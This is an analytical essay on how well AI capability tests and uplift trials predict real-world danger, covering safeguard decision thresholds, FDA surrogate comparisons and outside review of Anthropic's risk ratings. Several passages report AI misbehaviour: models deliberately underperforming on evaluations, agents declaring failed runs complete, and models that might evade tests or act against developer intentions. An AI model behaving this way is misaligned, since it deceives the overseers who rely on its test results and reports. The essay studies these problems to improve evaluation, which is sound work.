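Here the probability is the chance that the model is dangerous, and the harm is the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, allowing for the chance that nobody tries to misuse it. If that harm is $2 billion and the safeguards cost $20 million, the developer should use them when the probability is above 1%. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold rises to 2%.

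None of this makes early results more accurate, so a forecaster should still shrink a surprising figure toward what similar models have achieved. Suppose that lowers the estimated uplift for Opus 4 from 2.5 to 2.2 and leaves a 7% chance that the true figure is above 2.8. A forecaster who has to name one number should say 2.2, but a developer deciding about safeguards should care mostly about the 7% chance that the uplift is above 2.8.

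The rule can justify too much. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it will outweigh any drawback of caution, and the developer could never release anything. This is a real weakness because nobody knows the size of the harm to within a factor of ten. But the safeguards also harm people, such as a vaccine researcher who can't get an answer, and the comparison should include those harms. The case for acting on Opus 4 also didn't rest on a remote possibility, since the model was close to the company's threshold on roughly the right kind of test.

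### What an easy test can tell a developer

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. It gives the model an easy test, such as a biology exam. The test flags the model if it scores high and clears it if it scores low. It flags 95% of dangerous models, but also 60% of safe ones, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much use to a would-be attacker. Out of 1,000 such models:

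| | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 190 | 480 | 28% |
| Test clears the model | 10 | 320 | 3% |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 20% |

When an easy test raises no flag, the probability of danger falls from 20% to 3%, but when it does raise one, the probability rises only to 28%. Easy tests are therefore useful for ruling out danger, but a flag is weak evidence of it.

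Whether the result should change the decision depends on the stakes.

| Harm compared with cost of safeguards | Act if probability is above | No test (20%) | Cleared (3%) | Flagged (28%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 25% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| 10 times | 10% | Act | Don't act | Act |
| 100 times | 1% | Act | Act | Act |

In the last row, the developer should use the safeguards regardless of the test result, so the test doesn't affect the decision. A developer that skips safeguards because of a clear result is assuming that the harm is less than about 33 times the cost.

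A harder test, such as an uplift trial, has the opposite strengths. Suppose a small trial detects half of dangerous models, wrongly flags only 2% of safe ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the easy test. If the easy test has already flagged the model, a positive trial raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 28% to 91%. A negative trial lowers it to 17%, hardly better than where the developer started. Anthropic was in roughly this position, with high scores on several easy tests and a small trial result just below the threshold.

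### When a low score is good evidence

The 3% figure depends on the test catching 95% of dangerous models. The test is a proxy for the dangerous task, and as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify*, a low score is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the proxy to do the dangerous task. If there is another way to cause the harm, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

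Two of the tests in Anthropic's system card do poorly by this standard. Opus 4 stayed below the threshold on the laboratory quizzes because it was worse than people at reading scientific figures. But a novice could describe a figure in words, or might never need one, so a model can give dangerous help without reading figures. A model also doesn't have to beat experts on 80% of weapons questions to help someone who knows almost nothing. Anthropic did not rely on either result, and it considered the second unreliable because people had graded it by hand.

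The case for a test of basic biological knowledge is stronger, because a model that gets most of the biology wrong probably couldn't guide a beginner through a long project. Wrong advice seems to have held back many AI users in Active Site's laboratory trial.

A gap in coverage can make the exam much less reliable. Suppose a quarter of dangerous models could help by a route the exam doesn't cover, and the exam flags those models only as often as it flags safe ones. It then catches 86% of dangerous models instead of 95%, and the probability that a model is dangerous after a clear result rises from 3% to 8%.

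Barnett and Thiergart add that testers have to draw out everything a model can do. This may be feasible for misuse, because testers can use tools an attacker wouldn't have, such as a version of the model without safety training. They consider it much harder to justify for a model that might act on its own, because it could find a route no human tester had thought of or deliberately do badly on the test. They want development halted when a developer can't justify its assumptions, even if no test has found a danger. That is stricter than any major developer's practice, and halting would be a large sacrifice if the assumption turned out to be harmless. Their milder demand, that developers publish the assumptions and let outside experts review them, would be a small burden.

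### Acting on surrogates in drug regulation

Drug regulators also sometimes act before they have proof. The FDA can grant accelerated approval, as it did for bevacizumab in breast cancer, based on a surrogate endpoint that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, with confirmatory trials to follow. It accepts a higher risk of approving a useless drug because some patients would die waiting for certainty.

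Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) tracked cancer drugs after accelerated approval. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for 20 (43%) of the 46 uses that the FDA approved this way between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved.

The FDA gave regular approval to at least nine uses without evidence that patients lived longer or felt better. In many such cases, the confirmatory trial measured another surrogate, such as the time until the tumor grew. Some of those drugs may well extend life, but five years later patients still didn't know whether they did.

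A drug can stay on the market for years after a trial shows that it doesn't work. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found no benefit, but the manufacturer resisted withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress has given the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

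The ASL-3 decision was provisional in the same way. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. But it set no deadline and did not specify what result would show whether the model had reached the threshold. The closest thing to a confirmatory trial was Active Site's, which found no clear increase in the number of novices who completed the laboratory work but could not exclude a doubling. By February 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was already Claude Opus 4.6, so an answer about Opus 4 would have come too late to matter much.

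The comparison also makes the decision look less cautious. The FDA decides whether a drug can be sold, and Anthropic chose to sell Opus 4 before a larger trial had ruled out the danger. A more cautious company could have withheld the model until then. Whether that would have been better depends on how well the safeguards work.

### When models score high on every easy test

Developers' early safety arguments relied on models being too incapable to cause harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". After that, developers would have to argue that the measures around a capable model would prevent it from causing harm.

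This has largely happened for biological weapons. Anthropic now uses a narrower threshold, CB-1, which covers chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of one of the company's 2026 system cards, Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed it. The model gives specific information that saves even experts substantial time. Anthropic still rates the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible". That rating therefore has to depend mainly on safeguards and on how few people would attempt such an attack.

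In the earlier example, the exam would now flag every new model, safe or dangerous, so a flag would not change the developer's estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous.

Tests of safeguards can mislead in the same ways as tests of models. A classifier may block nearly every attack that testers try and still not be running where it should be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Someone had to check the deployed system to find this, because no laboratory test of the classifiers would have revealed it.

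Anthropic's written policy has also changed since 2025, when failing to rule out the threshold almost automatically triggered the next level of safeguards. Under version 3 of the policy, the company publishes a report every three to six months that assesses its models' abilities and safeguards together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February gives each type of risk an overall rating. It covers both the risk Anthropic adds to that from other companies' models and the risk if every developer behaved like Anthropic. By the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had also updated the policy's thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons.

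An overall judgment can take account of evidence that a fixed rule would miss, such as a flaw in a test, but it is also easier to skew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that version 3 dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also said that Anthropic has very strong biological safeguards because later uplift trials gave concerning results and because it has blocked possible attempts at misuse. His account gives some support to the 2025 decision to act early, though it concerns newer models and readers can't check trials they haven't seen.

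Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company runs cheap automated tests first. A high score can prompt a deeper investigation, which may include human trials, and a group of senior staff then advises on whether the model has reached the capability threshold. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, to give early warning. Both approaches fit the arithmetic above, with easy tests to clear weak models and harder ones for the rest. They stop working once every new model scores high enough to need further investigation, because the developer then needs a hard test for every release. OpenAI's simulated laboratory project for GPT-6.2 Astra could become such a test once the company sets a threshold for it.

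### Regular uplift trials

Rigorous tests take longer than developers usually wait before releasing a model. Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, saw four leading models launch while it was running. In an essay for METR, Righetti proposes a separate program of large randomized trials, perhaps two a year, that would not delay any particular release. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how informative those benchmarks were.

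Righetti says skilled people are scarcer than money for trials like Active Site's, which took four of them more than a year to set up. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for the laboratory quizzes that Anthropic used. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. A benchmark can be cheaper in the long run because testers can reuse it on new models, but this saves little if models become too capable for it within months.

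That last point matters because trial-level surrogacy needs many comparisons between systems. Two trials a year with three models each would give results for six models annually, if each model had enough participants. After three years, researchers could start to see whether the models with higher benchmark scores helped people more. The benchmarks might be obsolete by then, but the researchers would know whether to trust that kind of test.

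The proposal depends on the developer being able to tighten safeguards after release. A developer that controls access to its model can do this if a trial later finds a danger, though it will have run a higher risk for a few months. It can't do so once it has published the weights, because anyone may already have a copy. Righetti accepts that the proposal does not cover such releases, or risks too great to run even for a few months. In those cases, the trial would have to come before the release.

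Righetti also warns that trials may understate the risk. They measure what people who have just started using a model can do with it, and many participants are slow to learn how to get good answers. Outsiders may take months to build tools that make the model more useful, by which time the trial is over. Trials can also overstate the risk, for instance by supplying materials that an attacker would struggle to get, and nobody yet knows which error is larger. Given the consequences of each error, a developer should worry more about understating the risk. The developer could include a group of well-trained users with the best available tools. If even they gained little, that would be far better evidence for ruling out the risk than a null result among beginners.

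Righetti also advises building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop. Anthropic did this in 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need the safeguards. Early use also gives a developer time to reduce how many harmless questions its classifiers block, which makes the next precaution less burdensome.

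### Outside review of a low rating

Developers now judge the overall risk themselves, so it matters whether anyone else can check that judgment. METR (2026) reviewed the part about automated research in Anthropic's February report and found in May that the report did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating.

In October METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had raised its rating for that risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought "low" was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would have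 detected a higher risk.

That doubt makes the low rating much less informative. Suppose a company's methods would produce a rating of "low" in 95% of cases where the risk really is low, but also in half of the cases where it is high. Someone who started with a 20% probability of high risk should lower it only to 12% after seeing that rating. The review's main argument for agreeing with the rating is also an inability argument, like those that have already failed for biological weapons, and it will weaken as models become more capable.

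Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. It did leave some examples out of its own public report, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. For its November review of the section on automated research, METR had much more non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. METR still sees what Anthropic agrees to show it and cannot stop a release, whereas the FDA can demand a company's trial data and refuse to approve the drug.

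## Which demonstrations predicted real performance: the cases compared

Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4 before anyone knew how well its test results would predict its performance in real use. For the 12 AI demonstrations in the table, researchers now know this at least in part. The entry before an arrow describes the test and the one after it describes real use. Linked steps are steps that must all succeed in sequence in real use.

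| Demonstration | Grader → true endpoint | Operator | Physical steps | Linked steps | Average or best result | Prediction and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology exam, 2025 | Answer key → finished laboratory work | Model → novices | Many | Many | Average | Beat 94% of experts; 5.2% of novices finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| SWE-bench Verified | Automatic tests → maintainers' approval | Model → model | None | Few | Average | 58% passed; 23% acceptable, or 33% adjusted |
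| Coding scores and developers' speed, early 2025 | Automatic tests → working time | Model → developers | None | Several | Average | Developers expected 24% less time, took 19% more |
| METR's time horizon, 2026 | Automatic scoring → usable research work | Agent → agent | None | Many | Average | About 40 hours on tests, about 3 on delegated work |
| GPT-4's exploits, 2024 | Working exploit → the same | Agent → agent | None | Few | Best of five | 87%, but 40% per attempt; models of 2026 did far more |
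| AI Cyber Challenge | Flaw found → the same | Automated system → the same | None | Few | Seven teams combined | Carried over to real software |
| Simulated networks, 2026 | Control of an undefended network → a defended one | Agent → attackers with agents | None | Many | Average | Real break-ins have occurred; success rate unknown |
| Chatbots for novice hackers, 2025 | Completed attack → the same | Novices → agents | None | Many | Average | Little clear gain; an agent solved every challenge months later |
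| Chatbots on medical cases | Condition named → user's own decision | Model → the public | None | Few | Average | 95% alone, under 35% with users |
| AI Consult | Expert ratings → recovery | Clinical officers → the same | Routine care | Few | Average | Better decisions, as predicted; no proven benefit to health |
| Mammogram reading | Cancers found → dangerous cancers not missed | Radiologists → the same | Routine care | Few | Average | About as predicted |
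| Epic sepsis model | Any warning → a warning before doctors act | None → hospital staff | Routine care | Few | Average | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 reported, 0.63 found |

Early results came close to later ones in three rows: the AI Cyber Challenge, mammogram reading and AI Consult (for the quality of clinical decisions).

### What the good predictors had in common

In all three cases, whoever ran the system in the test also ran it in practice. Results fell sharply when untrained people used a model that had been tested alone. Zhang and colleagues had found the same on written biology tasks, where models often scored higher alone than with a novice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a high benchmark score doesn't imply that users will do better.

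A study at Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), also found a gap between what a model can explain and how much it helps its users. The researchers asked people with a little science education to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had a model and others had only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four fields, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons.

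A demonstration with the same operator as real use can still mislead if its grader checks the wrong thing. On SWE-bench Verified, the model worked alone whether tests or maintainers judged its patches, yet maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed the tests. METR (2026) found a similar gap when it counted as acceptable every patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way there, so missing finishing touches can't explain most of the gap. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that programmers often write tests for one particular fix, and such tests may reject other valid fixes.

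Exam scores can mislead even when the model operates the equipment itself instead of advising a novice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study of AI agents that operate an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface with a tiny probe. Success on questions about the field did not reliably predict success in the laboratory.

The number of linked steps seems to matter less than whether someone can tell when a step has failed. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed a 32-step simulated attack, where failures were obvious. A short medical conversation, by contrast, can go wrong without the patient noticing. Agents often miss their own failures too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models running in Claude Code, in which three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

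Physical work probably lowers real performance too, but the virology exam is the only case that led to unfamiliar physical work. Its users were also novices and its grader checked only answers, so the table doesn't show how much the physical work mattered by itself. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey of 637 scientists whose answers are consistent with physical work being a limit. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey used online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

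Any discount for physical work may be temporary. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into DNA experiments. People still had to build it, prepare its chemicals and deal with some equipment failures, and the experiments involved no cells or animals. Jia and colleagues would argue that basic laboratory skills deserve only a small discount even now.

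Picking the best of many results explains little of the gap between demonstrated and real performance in the table. The demonstrations in coding and medical advice reported average results and still had large gaps, so a forecaster who corrected only for the winner's curse would have missed them.

### How much 12 cases can show

Three good predictors are too few to prove that any one feature matters. The operator was the same in the test and in use in six of the 12 rows, including all three good predictors. A feature that covered six rows at random would include those three about 9% of the time, and at least one of five such features would do so about 38% of the time. Knowing that a test predicted performance well also makes it easy to describe the test as realistic.

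The outcomes are hard to compare because some are measured as percentages of people and others as hours of work. Even within biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials.

Published comparisons probably overrepresent surprising gaps between benchmark scores and real use, too. Few people will find it interesting that a high-scoring model turns out to be useful, so researchers have less reason to run or publish the study. Suppose 50 of 100 benchmarks predict real use well. If researchers publish 60% of the comparisons that show a gap and 20% of those that don't, 30 of the 40 published comparisons will report a gap.

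*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes a recurring pattern of strong benchmark scores but unreliable real-world usefulness, though its examples may have been selected in the same way. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that the relationship between scores and later usefulness is relatively unmapped.

Missing studies made the drugs look better in stroke research, but here they would make benchmarks look worse, so the discounts in the table are probably somewhat too large for a benchmark picked at random. Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing the benchmark and the comparison date in advance. Righetti's plan for twice-yearly trials, in an essay for METR (2026), would do this if the organizers also committed to publishing every result.

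### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug stays the same after its trial, but AI models and the ways people run them keep improving, so a forecast about AI needs a date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that a test that is run only once shows how models performed at that time. It also reports large gains on tests that researchers repeated with later models.

Forecasters can assume very different rates of improvement. After the virology trial, Parry and colleagues collected forecasts of the share of novices who would finish with AI. The medians were 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030, which implies that the odds of success will rise by about 64% in four years. If the odds instead doubled every four months, as the time horizons of software agents have, they would rise about 4,000-fold. Hands-on work is very unlikely to improve that fast, but a forecast of almost no improvement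 also needs justification.

Companies rarely revive a drug that has failed in a large trial, but when an AI demonstration fails, a later model may succeed. Newer models already no longer make some of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the virology trial, and METR (2026) thinks newer tools probably no longer cause the slowdown it found in its first trial of developers.

Forecasters should therefore give each negative result an expiry date, based on how far the system fell short and how fast similar systems are improving. If a system succeeds at 5% of tasks, its odds of success must double three times to reach a success rate of about 30%. If the odds double every four months, that takes a year.

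Drug trials estimate an average effect because doctors will give the drug to many patients, but one capable user may be enough for misuse. Suppose one user in 100 gains enough from a model to have a 50% chance of success, and the other 99 gain nothing. The average gain is half a percentage point. A group of 77 people, as in Active Site's trial, would have a 46% chance of including no such user.

Hong and colleagues therefore caution that their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate estimates for different kinds of user, since organized groups can pool their skills and insiders can get around checks that would stop a lone outsider. An average near zero helps predict what ordinary users will gain, but evidence that rules out a risk has to come from the most capable people who might plausibly misuse the model.

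AI developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, whereas a patient's body doesn't adapt to the test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of this training by comparing estimates of models' abilities from benchmarks on which a leading developer had publicly reported a score with estimates from the rest. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimizing for benchmarks or reporting them selectively. This is mildly reassuring, but a developer could optimize for a benchmark without reporting it, and an average over many benchmarks could hide inflated scores on a few.

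Models may also recognize an evaluation and behave differently. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, note that a model can deliberately underperform, hiding abilities that appear only after its release. Optimizing for a benchmark inflates scores and deliberate underperformance lowers them, so no single discount can correct for both. New, private tasks are a good way to counter the optimization, but to catch underperformance, testers have to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use.

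### Whether the comparison misleads more than it helps

A critic could reasonably conclude that forecasters should ignore the drug record. Applying it to GPT-4's hacking results would have badly misled them about the models of 2026. About nine in ten drugs fail in human testing, but nobody has shown that AI capabilities fail at a similar rate. Habitually doubting early results could also leave people unprotected when AI is near a dangerous capability threshold.

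This is a good argument against borrowing medicine's failure rates, and against assuming that demonstrations will overstate real performance by as much next year as they do today. It is a much weaker argument against asking the questions that drug researchers ask. The medical chatbots disappointed because the test left out the patient who had to describe the symptoms, a problem that doesn't depend on how drugs work. Schultzberg could apply trial-level surrogacy to changes in AI products without assuming that they resemble drugs.

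A bad surrogate also remains bad as models improve. A better model will score higher on the exam and help users more, but a forecaster still won't know how much help a given score implies. The drug comparison is most useful for judging what a system can do now and least useful for predicting what its successors will do.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer reports that a new agent completes 80% of the 50 research-planning tasks in a benchmark. A forecaster wants to know how often a typical user could use it to finish a whole project, which requires completing four such tasks in a row.

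The agent's 80% score may be high partly by luck. If similar agents average 60%, their true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a 50-task test has a standard error of about 6 points, then the shrinkage formula keeps 10² ÷ (10² + 6²), or 74%, of the agent's 20-point lead. The corrected score is 75%.

The forecaster then estimates how much of that score will carry over to real use. In METR's study, maintainers would have merged a third to a half as many patches as the grader passed, or a little under 60% as many after the adjustment for human patches. For the medical chatbots, the ratio was about 0.36. A reasonable range is 0.35 to 0.6, with a central estimate of 0.45. Multiplying 75% by 0.45 gives a 34% success rate per task, and about a 1.3% chance (0.34⁴) of four successes in a row.

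The last factor is a year of model progress. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, or three times a year. In the simple version of METR's curve, where b is 1, each doubling of the horizon also doubles the odds of success on a task of fixed length. Three doublings would raise the odds from about 0.5 (0.34/0.66) to about 4, for a success rate of 80% per task and 42% for the whole project. If performance in real use improves more slowly than test results and the odds double only once, the project rate would be about 6%.

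The forecaster is unsure how much of the score carries over, so the table repeats the calculation for four possibilities. The probabilities are judgments. The last row covers cases like mammogram reading, or a skilled user who gets the agent to perform as well as it did in the test.

| Share of the score that carries over | Probability | Success per task | Whole project now | In a year, after one doubling | In a year, after three doublings |
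|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 30% | 26% | 0.5% | 3% | 30% |
| 0.45 | 40% | 34% | 1.3% | 6% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 45% | 4% | 15% | 57% |
| 1 | 10% | 75% | 32% | 54% | 85% |

The median estimate for today is 1.3%, so a typical customer shouldn't rely on the agent for whole projects. The mean is almost 5%, and about two thirds of that comes from the last row.

Suppose the project is dangerous and the developer has set its threshold at a success rate of one in five. On the same evidence, there is a 10% chance the agent is already past the threshold. If one doubling and three doublings are equally likely, there is a 55% chance the agent's successor will be past the threshold in a year. Even at 10%, safeguards are worth having if the harm from going without them would be more than ten times their cost.

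The calculation treats the four tasks as independent, which probably makes the result too low. In Active Site's trial, multiplying the AI group's success rates on the three core tasks gives about 2%, but 5.2% of the group finished all three. For the internet-only group, the figures are 1.2% and 6.6%. Part of the reason is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. People who were good at one task were probably also better at the others. Only nine people finished all three tasks, so the size of the correction is very uncertain. A similar correction would raise the forecaster's 1.3% to between 3% and 7%.

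### Measuring how well a proxy predicts

The conversion range is the weakest part of this forecast because it comes from coding and medical advice, and the project involves neither. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to measure such conversions using uplift, which they define as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. Researchers would run uplift studies on both a safe proxy task and the target task it stands for, repeat this for many pairs of tasks, and check whether uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the target.

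When the target is a dangerous task, such as building a weapon, researchers would have to validate each proxy on similar but safe tasks before extending the findings to the target. Experts would judge similarity by rating each task on features such as the expertise, tools and time it needs.

The proposal is inconsistent about how well a proxy must predict. The main text gives an R² above 0.25 as an example of strong performance, but the appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of about 0.06. At a correlation of 0.25, a model whose uplift on the proxy is two standard deviations above average would be expected to have uplift on the target only half a standard deviation above average. A developer could not safely base a decision about safeguards on such a proxy.

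In the appendix's example, a proxy with a similarity score of 0.78 has an 88% chance of meeting the minimum. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the constants in that calculation for illustration and say real ones would have to come from data. With the same constants, a proxy with a similarity score of zero would still have a 68% chance, so the 88% is not evidence that the method works.

Real data would be noisy. Only one of the nine entries in a list of published uplift studies has public data. In that list, Claude Opus 4 has an uplift of 2.5 for planning how to acquire a biological weapon and 1.82 for a virus reconstruction task. This gap between tasks is almost as large as the gap between Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 in the planning trial.

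The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed without AI. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new capability. But even if 2% of people can do the task unaided, a comparison group of 76 has a 22% chance of containing no successes. Researchers would need a larger group, or an easier version of the task, to distinguish a new capability from chance.

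Once enough uplift studies exist, Vaccaro and colleagues would use several benchmark scores to predict the uplift of new models. Developers could then reserve human trials for spot checks and for models with worrying predictions. With few models, a formula that combines several benchmarks can look much more accurate than it is. One with five benchmarks and a constant can fit six models perfectly even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift. Researchers should instead choose one or two benchmarks in advance and test whether the scores add anything to a general measure of the model's ability, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* does for tests of common sense.
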